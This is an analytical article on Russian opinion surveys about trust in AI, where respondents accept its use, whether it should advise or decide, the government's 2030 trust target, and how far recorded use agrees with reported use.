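| Money | No figure | 33%, the same answer as for large purchases (Ozon†); 61% would not share financial data (Hi-Tech Mail) |
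| Personal matters | 45% of users have sought psychological support (Anketolog†); 17% let AI prepare personal letters (Hi-Tech Mail); 44% accept supervised help with messages (Odnoklassniki) | 35% for personal and life questions (Ozon†); 47% want no AI in personal messages (Odnoklassniki); 71% would not share personal data (Hi-Tech Mail) |

The questions in Ozon's and VK's surveys differed, but few respondents to either company accepted AI without limits. 11% accepted using it in every area of life, and 13% of Hi-Tech Mail's readers accepted using it with any kind of data. Only 4% of those readers thought AI could cope with almost any task, and fewer than 1% of Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail's respondents would let it answer personal messages on its own. A survey that included Russians who are offline would most likely find even fewer people without reservations.

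The surveys give weaker support to the popular idea that Russians trust AI with information and routine work but not with health, money or private life. The companies published refusal percentages almost only for the sensitive areas, so the gaps in the right-hand column don't show that nobody objects to AI elsewhere. Hi-Tech Mail's survey allows a comparison among the same readers, who were twice as likely to use AI for work documents as for personal letters, though this may be partly because people write few personal letters.

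The idea is probably still right, since a wrong answer about health or money can do more harm, and Rambler's respondents also put advice and explanations well ahead of other uses. To measure the difference, a company would have to ask the same people the same questions about each task, including whether they would let AI act without checking its work.

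## National surveys on trust and where AI may be used

Most of the company surveys either left out Russians who are offline or didn't explain how they found respondents. WCIOM's poll on the ethics of AI, published on 27 July 2026, used random telephone numbers, so it could reach people who never go online. Of its respondents, 86% wanted AI in at least some areas of life, but only 19% wanted it everywhere.

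WCIOM interviewed 1,600 adults on one day, Friday 3 July, with a maximum error of 2.5 points. Smak and colleagues explain that people with both a landline and a mobile are more likely to get a call, so WCIOM corrects for each person's chance of selection. One day leaves little time to ring back people who don't answer, so the poll probably under-represents busy people. It is unclear whether busy people are keener on AI than others.

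### Where Russians want AI

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI only in some areas of life | 67% | – | 67% |
| Use AI everywhere | 18% | – | 19% |
| Don't use AI at all | 11% | – | 9% |
| AI products need a label | 69% | 73% | 77% |

WCIOM describes attitudes to the use of AI as stable since 2023, and the figures support this. With 1,600 people in each poll, the share opposed to all use could differ by about two points by chance, so even its fall from 11% to 9% may not be real.

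Meanwhile, far more people started using AI. ISSEK found that, as of 2024, 16% of internet users had ever tried a generative AI tool, and WCIOM found in July 2026 that 78% had used neural networks in the past year. The two surveys asked different questions, but that doesn't explain most of the gap. Many Russians evidently started using AI without concluding that it should be used everywhere.

The answer "only in some areas", given by 67%, covers both a person who would allow AI everywhere except in court and one who would allow it only in video games. The share could therefore stay at 67% even if most of these people had come to accept AI in several more areas since 2023.

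Demand for labels rose from 69% to 77%, far more than the three points or so that chance could explain. But only 22% of Ozon's respondents trusted information less on learning that AI had prepared it. If that held for the whole country, at least 55% of Russians would want labels without trusting labelled information less. They may want to know when to check a text more carefully, or whether a photograph shows something that happened.

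WCIOM also asked who should own the rights to what AI makes. According to RIA Novosti, 41% thought AI products should have no copyright, while another 41% would give the rights to people, either the user (22%) or the developers (19%).

Among men, 24% favoured using AI everywhere, which implies about 15% among women if men are 45% of adults. A nine-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Support was higher still, at 27–29%, among millennials, whom WCIOM defines as people born between 1982 and 2000 (roughly 25 to 44 years old at the time). Active internet users also favoured using AI everywhere more often than others did.

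Even among millennials, about seven in ten did not want AI everywhere. Ozon found full trust highest among people aged 18 to 24, while WCIOM singled out a somewhat older group. Both results may be right, because a person can trust a chatbot for homework and still not want AI in hospitals. But a national poll of 1,600 people includes perhaps 130 under 25, and chance could shift the result for that group by seven or eight percentage points.

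### Can AI decide ethically?

Only 6% of WCIOM's respondents thought AI could already make decisions in line with ethical and moral norms. Another 19% thought it would be able to within five years, and about a third thought it never would.

News outlets disagree slightly about that third. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported 33%, while RIA Novosti and the business daily Vedomosti reported 34%. WCIOM's summary gives only "a third". The outlets may have rounded a result close to 33.5% differently, or one may have made a mistake. The difference doesn't matter, because the margin of error for this answer is 2.3 points either way.

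A more serious problem is that Vedomosti's headline says 34% of Russians will be unable to entrust moral decisions to AI, when the respondents gave an opinion about what AI will be able to do. A person could believe that AI will one day apply moral rules well and still want a human judge, because a judge can be held accountable for the verdict.

Oleg Mavrin, a WCIOM expert, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that eight in ten do not believe algorithms can act according to ethical norms. This seems to refer only to today's AI. Subtracting the 19% who expect AI to be able to do so within five years and the 34% who never expect it from 80% leaves 27%, who presumably think it will take longer. That would mean 46% believe AI will learn to decide ethically, in addition to the 6% who believe it already has. These estimates could be off by several points because "eight in ten" is a round number. Still, roughly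 half of Russians probably think AI can eventually make ethical decisions, which is not apparent from headlines about the sceptical third.

Some people who doubt AI's morals still want it used. Since 86% wanted AI in some or all areas and 34% thought it would never decide ethically, at least 20% must have held both views.

### Attitudes, experience and skill

The research company OMI conducted a much larger national survey for HSE's International Center for the Study of Institutions and Development, questioning 6,452 adults online between 4 and 27 August. The results appear in an HSE report edited by the centre's director, Anton Kazun, *Восприятие технологий искусственного интеллекта населением России* ("How the population of Russia perceives AI technologies"). CNews reported that 41% considered AI's influence positive, 11% negative, and 40% equally good and bad.

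This is a useful comparison for Ozon's 61%, although it doesn't measure trust. HSE's unfavourable share is almost the same as the roughly 10% of Ozon's respondents who distrusted AI, and both are close to the 9% in WCIOM's poll who opposed any use of it. Firm opposition was thus around a tenth in all three surveys, though they asked different questions and recruited people differently. Some of this agreement may be luck, but it suggests that Ozon's survey didn't miss many opponents.

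The surveys differ mainly in how many people took the middle position. HSE's "equally good and bad" option, like Ozon's neutral answer, kept the favourable share down. If the HSE respondents who chose it had split evenly between the other two answers, 61% would have been positive, the same share as in Ozon's survey.

People also give more pessimistic answers when asked about humanity as a whole. In April 2023, the Public Opinion Foundation found that 33% saw bad consequences for humanity in the spread of neural networks, three times HSE's 11%. A change in opinion over three years could explain part of the gap, but many worried people would have chosen HSE's middle answer.

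HSE's online survey left out people who don't use the internet, but including them would probably lower the 41% by only a couple of points.

Experience of AI made a bigger difference than this. Among users, 57% saw AI's influence as positive, compared with 53% of people aged 18 to 29. Non-users were the most likely to see it as negative, at 16%, compared with 12% of people over 60 and 12% of those without higher education, so neither age nor education divided respondents very sharply on this point.

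HSE's "users" must be a narrower group than everyone who has tried AI. If they had made up 78% of the sample, the share WCIOM found among internet users, their positive answers alone would have come to 44% of all respondents, more than the 41% HSE found in total. HSE probably counted only people who use AI more regularly.

HSE's report also finds that willingness to delegate tasks to AI depends on the area, on whether people know how to use AI, and on whether they have previously handed decisions to other people or to technology. People who know how to use AI may be more willing to delegate because practice has taught them which tasks it does well, or people who already trust it may practise more.

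The connection with earlier delegation is more revealing. People who let an accountant handle their taxes or a navigator choose their route have found that they can give up a decision and live with the result. Someone who checks every bill himself may refuse to let AI decide for the same reason he refuses to let other people decide. Some of the reluctance that surveys record as distrust of AI is therefore probably a reluctance to let anyone else decide.

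ISSEK, HSE's statistics institute, also studied both skill and trust in an online survey of internet users. It asked about AI users' skills, how far they trust AI services and which functions they would hand over, according to a release that CNews carried on 8 October. Percentages of AI users, such as Anketolog's 92%, are not directly comparable with Ozon's 61%.

### Schools, benefits and banks

Of the sectors listed, HSE's respondents were most likely to approve of AI in education (61%) and social support (55%).

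The result for education is easier to understand. According to the report, people tend to support AI in education as an auxiliary tool that helps tailor teaching to the pupil. A mother may be happy for software to pick her son's next algebra exercise because his teacher will notice if it picks badly, but she might feel quite differently about software that decides whether he gets into university.

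Support for AI in social support is more surprising, because it involves decisions about people's income. In 2021, 85% of HSE's respondents wanted a person, not an AI system, to make the final decision on public services. In 2026, a majority approved of AI in social support, which is one of those services. Opinion may have changed, but the wording alone could explain the difference. CNews describes the 2026 result as approval for introducing AI and for making decisions "based on" it, which could mean either a program that sorts applications for an official to sign or one that replaces the official.

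Respondents may also picture different decisions. A widow who receives a payment automatically, without collecting certificates, has no reason to ask for a human, but she would have good reason to if the program rejected her claim. Asking separately about granting and refusing benefits would show whether the 55% accept AI deciding claims either way or only approving them faster.

A survey by the bank VTB gives more detail about individual tasks. VTB asked about a humanoid robot in a bank branch ahead of the St Petersburg economic forum in the spring, so its respondents were thinking of a machine they could talk to, not a program in the background. www1.ru's *Without human involvement* (2026) reports these answers:

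- 74% would take information about deposits from the robot.
- 61% would report fraud to it.
- 57% would open an account or order a card with its help.
- 34% would not trust it with a loan or mortgage.
- 47% would not want it to handle complaints.

Providing information was the most acceptable task, as in Rambler's survey. People's answers didn't simply follow the amount of money at stake. Although fraud can empty an account, more people were ready to report it to the robot than to order a card from it. More also refused to bring the robot a complaint than refused to apply to it for a loan, though many complaints concern a small fee or a rude cashier and a mortgage can last for decades.

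The amount of discretion each task needs probably explains this better. Somebody reporting fraud wants the card blocked at once, which a machine can do by following a rule. People who complain want the bank to admit a mistake or make an exception, and they may well doubt that a robot has the power to do either. The figures are only suggestive, because VTB reported acceptance for the first three tasks and refusal for the other two. For example, up to 66% might have accepted the robot for a loan, which is more than accepted it for opening an account.

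WCIOM's 2024 healthcare poll and its repeat of questions from the American Pew Research Center also point to more caution about AI in sensitive areas. These seem to include situations where a person wants somebody to listen or where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

### An adviser, not a decider?

The most common summary of Russian opinion is that people accept AI as an adviser but not as a decision-maker. WCIOM's July poll supports this view well, with 82% wanting AI only as a helper. A joint survey by Sber and Rambler in November found almost the same share. В городе N's *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026), from a local news site, reports that 80% wanted AI to help with important matters such as medicine or finance but not decide them. Another 13% would give it simple tasks and leave difficult ones to people, and 2% would let it decide independently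 if its reliability had been proven.

The sponsors of the November survey sell or promote AI and had no obvious reason to understate people's willingness to rely on it. Its results and the 85% figure from 2021 make it very likely that a large majority of Russians want humans to make the final decisions on serious questions.

It is much less clear that they want it on all questions. The press reported WCIOM's 82% in two ways, and Kozlova's version, which limits it to matters of life and health, seems more likely to be right. Mavrin, commenting for WCIOM, said that most people insist on a human as the last resort where a mistake would have especially serious consequences. The headline on the Sber and Rambler survey left out the words "in important matters", and a similar qualifier could have been dropped from WCIOM's result.

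If Kozlova is right, these polls don't show that four fifths of Russians object to AI making small decisions. They already live with many such decisions, as when a spam filter hides an email or a video site selects what plays next. Most would surely say no if pollsters named such cases and asked whether they wanted a human to approve each one.

The 82% who wanted AI only as a helper do not necessarily accept it, since someone who wants no AI at all might choose that answer as the most restrictive one on offer. But WCIOM put both questions to the same 1,600 people, and 86% wanted AI in at least some areas, so at least 68% must have given both answers. Most Russians therefore accept AI in some areas but want humans to make the decisions. In WCIOM's other July poll, 58% of users similarly described a neural network as a consultant for them, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

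Better AI might not change many minds, since only 2% would let a system decide even when the answer option said it was proven reliable. However, respondents apparently had to pick one answer, so anyone who would tolerate a proven system but prefers a human doctor would have joined the 80%. The share who would tolerate such a system is therefore higher than 2%, possibly much higher.

In the same survey, 37% of respondents said the chance to turn to a human specialist at any moment would increase trust in neural networks. This was the most common answer, followed by explanations of the AI's answers (25%), published results of independent checks (24%), and openness from developers about how their models work (14%). Respondents weren't asked whether they would accept an AI's decision if they could appeal it to a human, though many might.

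It also left out the drawbacks of relying on a human. In these questions, a competent person is always available for free, so respondents give up nothing by preferring one. In a small town, the real choice may be between an AI reading an X-ray today and a radiologist reading it in three weeks. In a government office, it may be between a program and an official who favours his friends. Given choices like these, many more respondents could support letting AI decide, or they could prefer to wait three weeks for a human. Given HSE's finding about people who have delegated before, comparing AI with a human stranger would also show how much of the resistance is specifically to AI.

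The word "decides" is also ambiguous. A doctor who approves every suggestion from a program without reading the scan is formally the decider, but the program has made the diagnosis. Among Anketolog's users, 53% said they regularly acted on AI's advice. Some no doubt weigh the advice carefully first. For those who don't, whether AI is called an adviser or a decider mostly affects who is blamed for mistakes.

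In HSE's August survey, 58% of respondents held themselves responsible for the consequences of using AI, CNews reported. The share was 70% among people with higher education and 49% among those with secondary schooling or less. If 82% of these respondents also wanted a human to decide, as in WCIOM's survey, at least 24% would want this without holding themselves responsible. Some of them may hold the developer responsible, or the doctor or official who consulted the program.

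## Repeated surveys and the government's interest in trust

WCIOM has asked the same question about trust in AI more than once, so its results can be compared to see whether trust has risen. In November 2024, 52% of the 1,601 adults it surveyed trusted AI technologies and 38% did not, according to TASS's *Over half of Russians trust AI technologies, survey shows*. WCIOM said trust was unchanged since 2022 and distrust was six percentage points higher.

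The rise in distrust is almost certainly real, because chance could account for a difference of only a little over three points between two polls of this size. As awareness of AI grew rapidly over those two years, distrust rose but trust did not. People who distrusted AI mentioned system failures and errors (28%), AI escaping human control (26%) and malicious use (23%).

More recent surveys that repeated questions about other attitudes don't suggest a surge of enthusiasm either. Respondents' answers to WCIOM on where AI may be used barely changed between 2023 and 2026. Karpenko reported that in the six months to July 2026, the share of internet users who expect AI to do them more good than harm stayed at 64% and the share who expect more harm stayed at 19%, even though use rose from 73% to 78%. According to CNews, the job-search service SuperJob found that Russians' expectations of AI fell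 over the year to June 2026.

### Sber's three surveys

Sber's neuroscience laboratory used the same method to survey about 1,000 people in each of 2019, 2022 and 2025. В городе N published the bank's account of the results in July 2026. Respondents were aged 18 to 55, lived in cities of more than 100,000 people, and actively used smartphones and the internet but did not work in IT. They rated AI on 14 pairs of opposites, such as "transparent" and "murky" or "controllable" and "uncontrollable".

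Most of the positive ratings peaked in 2022. In 2025 respondents saw AI as useful and progressive, but as less transparent, definite and controllable than before. Sber published no scores for the pairs, so the size of the fall is unknown.

Sber also wrote of "growing trust in the technology" but gave no figure for trust in any year. This claim is hard to reconcile with its own ratings, since people who find a technology less transparent and harder to control would not normally trust it more. More than 80% support the further development of AI, but Sber gave no earlier figure that would show a trend.

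The clearest change is in customer service, where the share who would choose a human over a chatbot rose from 61% in 2019 to 69% in 2025. Chance could explain about four of those eight points if the samples were random. Many respondents have probably dealt with unhelpful chatbots at banks and other companies since 2019, so their answers may reflect those experiences more than their views of AI in general.

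Acceptance in 2025 varied a great deal by sector:

- 63% did not object to AI in online shops.
- 47% accepted it at mobile operators.
- 38% accepted it in banks, and the same share in public services.
- 35% accepted it in medicine, but only 16% approved of it for diagnosis and 10% for surgery.
- 22% accepted it in insurance.

Sber described a trend for only one sector, insurance, where acceptance of AI fell in 2022 and has not recovered. Surprisingly, acceptance is lower in insurance than in medicine, where mistakes can kill. Perhaps people suspect that insurers would use AI to deny their claims, and so distrust the insurers at least as much as the software.

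The share of 18- to 30-year-olds who thought automation threatened their skills fell from 47% to 39%. But if each survey included about 300 people of that age, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly eight points.

A larger problem is that the meaning of "AI" changed between the surveys. Sber notes that people in 2019 thought mainly of voice assistants and driverless cars. Someone who called AI predictable then may have been thinking of a smart speaker that set a timer. In 2025 she may have been thinking of a chatbot that writes a different answer each time, so her ratings could fall even if her opinion of the speaker hadn't changed. Sber attributes the 2022 peak to generative neural networks, but whether that explanation works depends on when in 2022 it did the survey, since ChatGPT came out only on 30 November.

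Sber presented its AI products to Vladimir Putin in December 2024, according to the President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), so it had little reason to exaggerate people's growing preference for humans. Its interpretation deserves more caution. Andrei Kurpatov, the laboratory's scientific director, sees a move from idealisation to a balanced understanding and calls it a sign of maturity, but the same ratings would also fit disappointment.

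### Asking the same people twice

Suppose 50% of one sample trust AI and 55% of the next year's sample do. Some people may have changed their minds, or the second sample may have included more people who already trusted AI. A panel study removes most of this doubt by questioning the same people again. It can also reveal changes that cancel out in the totals, since a five-point rise could mean that 5% of people gained trust, or that 20% gained it and 15% lost it.

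The research company ROMIR and HSE's School of Communications ran an online survey in 2024 and repeated it in 2025. Each wave had 2,500 respondents aged 18 to 65 with relatively advanced IT skills, so the results describe fairly confident users. According to the second report, *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян* (2025) ("Information technologies as Russians perceive them"), 81.2% of the 2024 respondents, or about 2,030 people, answered again in 2025. About 470 new respondents replaced those who dropped out.

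The change in any total is then

total change = 0.812 × (change among those who stayed) + 0.188 × (newcomers' figure − dropouts' earlier figure)

The share of respondents who use AI rose 11.9 points, from 27.3% to 39.2%. Many of the people who took part in both waves must have started using AI between them. If none had, use among the newcomers would have to be 63 points higher than it had been among the dropouts (11.9 / 0.188), which is not believable. The share who use AI several times a week more than doubled, from 7.7% to 17.3%.

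Smaller changes are less certain. The share of respondents who were not worried about the spread of technology in everyday life rose from 39.5% to 42.6%. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind if the share was 16 or 17 points higher among people who joined the survey than among those who dropped out. The worried share barely changed, from 24.9% to 24.3%, but within it the plain "yes" answers rose from 6.7% to 8.8% while "rather yes" fell.

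ROMIR and HSE asked what feelings "modern technologies" arouse, on ten five-point scales, but did not ask directly about trust in AI. Nine of the ten averages fell slightly, including the one for the scale from distrust to friendliness, though all ten stayed on the positive side. HSE and ROMIR consider these changes insignificant.

They also asked whether AI is currently better or worse than human intelligence at eight things. The table uses the 2025 report and the 2024 report on the first wave.

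| Ability | AI is better, 2024 → 2025 | AI is worse, 2024 → 2025 | Hard to say, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 61.8% → 63.5% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 24.1% → 22.9% |
| Storing information | 61.6% → 57.4% | 13.5% → 14.8% | 24.9% → 27.8% |
| Analysing information | 53.9% → 40.8% | 18.8% → 25.3% | 27.3% → 33.9% |
| Making logical connections | 40.5% → 36.1% | 29.9% → 29.2% | 29.6% → 34.7% |
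| Ability to learn | 37.1% → 31.3% | 32.1% → 35.2% | 30.8% → 33.5% |
| Generating new ideas | 28.3% → 29.0% | 42.1% → 38.0% | 29.6% → 33.0% |
| Setting and reaching goals | 26.0% → 23.7% | 42.3% → 40.2% | 31.7% → 36.2% |
| Creative work | 14.6% → 15.4% | 58.1% → 51.8% | 27.3% → 32.8% |

The biggest change is the 13-point drop in the share who think AI analyses information better than people do. The newcomers can't account for a drop that large. Uncertainty also grew about every ability except finding information, which is what one would expect from people who have seen chatbots summarise some reports well but invent figures in others.

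In ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic*, the company's president, Andrei Milekhin, gives a different account. He says that experience has convinced a growing share of people that AI is inferior to humans in creative work and in generating new ideas, and the 2025 report's summary makes the same claim. But the charts show that both shares fell. The growth in "hard to say" answers doesn't fully explain the declines. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI worse at creative work still fell from 80% to 77%, and the share who thought it worse at generating new ideas fell from 60% to 57%.

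Milekhin may still be right that experience changes people's view of AI, since people did become more sceptical about AI's use in analysis. ROMIR could use its panel to test this by comparing people who started using AI between the waves with people who didn't, but the published results give only totals for each year.

Fears changed in a more consistent way.

| Scenario | Worried, 2024 → 2025 | Think it possible, 2024 → 2025 |
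|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trust photos, videos or calls any more | 44.3% → 51.1% | 49.7% → 55.7% |
| Companies or countries use technology maliciously | 41.2% → 49.5% | 48.2% → 56.7% |
| AI controls weapons | 35.9% → 40.3% | 37.8% → 29.6% |
| AI escapes its creators' control | 34.4% → 30.7% | 38.5% → 34.3% |
| AI, robots or technology threaten humanity's existence | 32.8% → 31.4% | 37.3% → 27.0% |
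| Robots rise up and subjugate humanity | 29.6% → 29.9% | 32.6% → 27.8% |

(The 2025 report prints a rise of 4.8 points for the likelihood of a robot uprising, but the two values show a fall of that size.)

Respondents thought it less likely that AI would act against people and more likely that people would use technology against each other. Sociologists at the Russian Academy of Sciences found a similar shift in their annual monitoring. By June 2024, fears about employment had given way to fears of misinformation, scams and deepfakes, and anxiety had not fallen, according to *Expension of Artificial Intelligence*. A single question about trust in AI would miss this shift, because someone who has stopped worrying about robots but now doubts voice messages from her bank might give the same answer as before.

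### The 80% target

The Russian government has an official target of raising the level of citizens' trust in AI technologies to at least 80% by 2030, from 55% in 2022. TASS quotes the target from Presidential Decree 124 of 15 February 2024, which amended the national AI strategy that runs to 2030.

TASS also lists targets of 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from 3,000, and a fivefold increase in the volume of AI services. Trust matters for such plans because an AI system in a clinic or benefits office can be useless, however well it works, if citizens refuse to deal with it. Anna Kartasheva, a researcher at HSE's ANR-Lab, argues that trust is a measurable parameter that helps officials make decisions and adapt technologies to people.

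The amended strategy also defines "trusted" AI technologies by their properties. They must meet safety standards, respect principles such as non-discrimination and ethics, and rule out harm to people and violations of their basic rights, according to a presentation published by CNews (2025). People could distrust a system that meets this definition or trust one that falls far short of it, and the 80% target measures only public opinion.

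The sentence TASS quotes doesn't identify the pollster or the question, but the 55% probably comes from WCIOM. Chance could produce a difference of up to 3.5 points between two polls of 1,600 people, so if WCIOM had found 55% in 2022, it could fairly have called trust "unchanged" at 52% in 2024. WCIOM also works with the government's National Centre for AI Development, and the two jointly reported that about 43% of organisations use AI, according to www1.ru's *Более 40% организаций в России применяют ИИ* (2024). A copy of the national AI portal's page *Regulatory* cites WCIOM as finding that 32% distrust AI, six points below the 2024 figure.

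If the 55% figure came from WCIOM, trust had made no progress towards the target by November 2024. An even rise from 55% to 80% would have brought it to about 61% by then. To go from 52% to 80% in six years, trust would have to rise by almost five percentage points a year, faster than it has moved in any of these surveys. Even if the 10% of respondents who were undecided all came to trust AI, nearly half of those who distrust it would also have to change their minds.

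The government doesn't seem to have published a later value. At a round table in November 2025, Mikhail Mamonov, who directs political research at WCIOM, again put trust at 52%, according to Realnoe Vremya's *How AI in Russia violates consumer rights and shapes the political agenda*. He may have been repeating the 2024 result. If the figure was new, trust had stayed the same for another year.

### Adoption is easier to count

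That same month, Putin ordered a national plan for introducing AI and a headquarters to run the industry. He wanted a body that could set tasks and check the results, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*. In late September 2026, a government subcommittee considered the plan's indicators for 2027–2030. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the plan has more than 170 federal indicators across 16 sectors, with 32 agencies responsible for meeting them. Further indicators will track the growth of the AI market and how widely each sector uses AI.

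Rossiyskaya Gazeta's report mentions no indicator of citizens' trust. The full list of indicators may include one, but Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko emphasised AI's effects on the economy, social services and public administration. The strategy's target for trust would remain in force even if the plan omitted it, but perhaps no agency would then be responsible for meeting it.

Grigorenko had earlier announced a survey of organisations and executive bodies to supply data for the strategy's indicators, according to HSE. Such a survey can show whether a hospital has bought a diagnostic program, but not whether patients trust the program.

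This emphasis on adoption could work against trust. An agency that must raise AI use in its sector could replace its telephone operators with a chatbot. Its indicator would improve, but people who used to reach an operator might prefer a human, as 69% of respondents in Sber's survey did.

### Could a target distort the measurement?

Officials who have a target to reach may look for a question that produces a higher figure instead of winning people's trust. Anketolog's 92% among users already exceeds the target. Leaving the undecided out of WCIOM's 2024 result would raise trust from 52% to 58% without anyone changing their mind. Asking about harmless uses first or moving the poll online would probably raise it further. Each change could have an innocent justification, such as lower cost.

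There is no sign that WCIOM has done this. Although it is state-owned, it published a flat result and a rise in distrust in the same year that Putin signed the decree. But 2030 was still six years away, and the temptation will be stronger when officials have to report on the final result.

The argument for a target is that without one, officials could choose a different flattering survey every year. When Russia adopted the strategy in 2019, CSET (2019), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised its measures of progress as vague. Because the official figure starts at 55%, anyone can compare it with 52% and see that trust has not risen. They could not do this if the strategy had only promised to "strengthen public trust".

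This argument works only if the question stays the same too. The decree sets a number, but if the choice of question remains open, officials have a reason to improve the figure and could do so fairly easily by changing the question. The government could easily address this by naming the pollster and publishing the exact question, the answers on offer, the questions that came before it and the way the pollster found respondents. It could also report distrust alongside trust. In the 2024 poll, opinion would have looked stable from the trust figure alone, although distrust rose by six points.

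People will come to understand the same survey question differently over time, as they did with "AI" between Sber's surveys. By 2030 WCIOM may have good reason to ask about something more specific, such as AI that acts on a person's behalf. If it asked a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one, it could measure the effect of the new wording, and officials couldn't count that effect as progress.

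## Reported and recorded use of AI

Russians have taken up AI faster than earlier survey answers suggested. In ISSEK's 2024 survey, 16% of internet users had tried a generative AI tool and 46% of the rest wanted to, which together make about 55% of internet users. In June 2026, WCIOM found that 78% of internet users had used neural networks in the past year. The surveys covered slightly different ages and used different wording, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 23-point gap. Many people who did not want to try AI in 2024 must have used it since.

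### How many adults use AI

WCIOM surveyed 3,209 adults online from 25 to 27 June and stated a maximum error of 1.7 percentage points. The result was five points higher than the 73% WCIOM found half a year earlier. If the earlier poll was about as large, chance could account for roughly two of those five points.

Of those who used neural networks, 58% did so at least once a week, up from 51%. RIA Novosti described the 58% as a share of "respondents", which makes weekly use look more common than it is. It also reported that 23% used them one to three times a month and 13% less often.

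| Reported use | Share of users | Share of internet users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the past year | 100% | 78% | 71% |
| At least monthly | 81% | 63% | 57% |
| At least weekly | 58% | 45% | 41% |

The last column again assumes that 91% of adults are online and that nobody offline uses AI.

The share of internet users who use AI weekly rose from 37% to 45% in half a year. Growth in the number of AI users alone would have added only two or three points, so most of the rise came from people using AI more often.

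Even among internet users with minimal digital skills, 58% had tried neural networks in the past year. This figure probably overstates use among all Russians with minimal digital skills, because people who struggle with the internet seldom join online survey panels.

78% of internet users had used neural networks, but only 64% expected AI to do them more good than harm. At least 14% of internet users had therefore used neural networks without expecting a net benefit from AI.

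### What audience measurement records

People may forget or exaggerate their use of AI, so it helps to compare their survey answers with Mediascope's records of visits to websites and apps. In September 2026, 55% of Russians over 12 used AI services and 12% did so on a given day, according to Sostav.ru's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла более чем в два раза* (2026).

Mediascope's 55% is close to the 57% of adults who told WCIOM they use AI monthly. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that more than half of Russians now use AI in a typical month. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Mediascope left out chatbots in messengers and AI answers in search engines. A third estimate, 56%, comes from geoboost, a company that tracks how often brands appear in AI answers. It adds little confirmation because geoboost based its market estimate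 on data from WCIOM and Mediascope.

The two methods agreed much less a year earlier. In October 2025, Mediascope recorded 26% of the population using AI in a month, according to www1.ru's *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (2025). WCIOM's figures from around the end of that year imply that 34% of adults used it every week. Some respondents may have exaggerated, or used messenger bots and search answers that Mediascope doesn't count. If many of them have since moved to apps it does count, recorded use will have grown faster than actual use.

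Some of the growth is real. Vedomosti's *Еженедельное число пользователей «Алисы AI» достигло 41 млн человек* (2026) reports that Yandex's chatbot, Alisa AI, received five times as many requests in the first week of September 2026 as a year before.

Daily use is much rarer than monthly use. Mediascope's figure for daily use, 12%, is far below the 32% who reported it in Ozon's October survey and half the 24% of American adults who told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots daily. Ozon left out teenagers and people over 55, and its respondents may also have counted AI in maps and shopping sites.

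Daily and monthly reach together show how often the average user turns up:

days of use per month = 30 × daily reach / monthly reach

For September 2026 this gives 30 × 12 / 55, or about 6.5 days. For October 2025 it gives about 6 days, and rounding in the published percentages could account for the difference. The audience doubled, but the average user opened an AI service on hardly any more days per month. WCIOM found a clearer rise in frequency. Both findings can be right if experienced users began using AI more often while many occasional users joined them.

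### Where "every ninth Russian" came from

One Russian in nine (11%) uses AI, according to a RIA Novosti headline of 21 April 2026. The figure comes from the analytics service of the mobile operator Beeline, which used aggregated, anonymised data for the first quarter of the year, www1.ru reported the same day. In WCIOM's poll, the figure was 71% of adults.

Differences in the population and period covered explain only a small part of the gap between the WCIOM and Beeline figures. Converting WCIOM's 78% of internet users into a share of all adults has already removed seven points. WCIOM asked about a whole year and Beeline's data cover three months, but 57% of adults reported using AI at least monthly, and nearly all of them should appear in three months of data. Use also grew between the winter and June, but only by a few points on WCIOM's measure. That leaves a gap of about 40 points.

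Most of this difference must come from what Beeline counts as use and what a mobile operator can see. Chatbot requests sent over home Wi-Fi or from an office computer don't pass through Beeline's mobile network. A VPN hides which service a customer is using, and to the operator an AI answer inside a search page looks much like any other search. WCIOM's respondents could count all of these uses. Beeline may also have counted only people who used AI regularly. Its 11% is much closer to Mediascope's figures for daily use (5% in October 2025 and 12% the following September) than to those for monthly use.

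The ages in Beeline's data also call for caution. Its most active users were 35 to 55, while Mediascope found in 2025 that about half of people aged 12 to 24 used AI monthly, twice the average for the population. Geoboost estimates that people under 25 make up 43% of the daily audience but only 17% of the population over 12. Parents often buy their children's SIM cards, so an operator may record a child's use as a parent's. Young people may also use Wi-Fi and VPNs more, which would hide some of their use from the operator.

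WCIOM's poll is therefore a much better guide to how many Russians use AI. Beeline's data are more useful for tracking its own customers over time. In September, for example, those customers spent 23% more time using neural networks, according to A42.ru's *Клиенты Билайна стали проводить в нейросетях на 23% больше времени* (2026).

### Do more than half of Russians use Russian models?

Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said on 24 September 2026 that more than half of citizens use Russian AI models and that "this shows the quality of Russian models". Vesti's report of the interview (2026) gives no source for the figure and doesn't state the period it covers, although the share of people counted as users depends heavily on that period.

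| Service | Country | Monthly, share of people over 12 (Mediascope) | Weekly users (geoboost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa AI | Russia | 48% | 30.9 million |
| DeepSeek | China | 11% | 6.1 million |
| GigaChat | Russia | 5% | 5.7 million |
| ChatGPT | United States | Not in the top three | 8.2 million |

Alisa AI's 48% represents 59 million people, according to RB.ru's report on the same data (2026). Together, Alisa AI and GigaChat, the two Russian services, reached between 48% and 53% in September, depending on how many GigaChat users also used Alisa AI. The overlap is probably large, since 55% had used any AI and 48% had used Alisa AI. If GigaChat's users were as likely as other AI users to have used Alisa AI, the combined total would be about 49%.

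By Mediascope's count, the share for a single month is just under half, so Grigorenko's claim narrowly fails. The share would very likely pass half if the count included messenger bots and AI answers in Yandex's search, or if it covered a whole year. The claim is wrong for weekly use. Geoboost's estimates, published in Sostav.ru's *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (2026), imply that no more than 30% of people over 12 use the two Russian services each week. Vedomosti reported 41 million weekly users for Alisa AI, 10 million more than geoboost, but that would raise the total only to about 38%.

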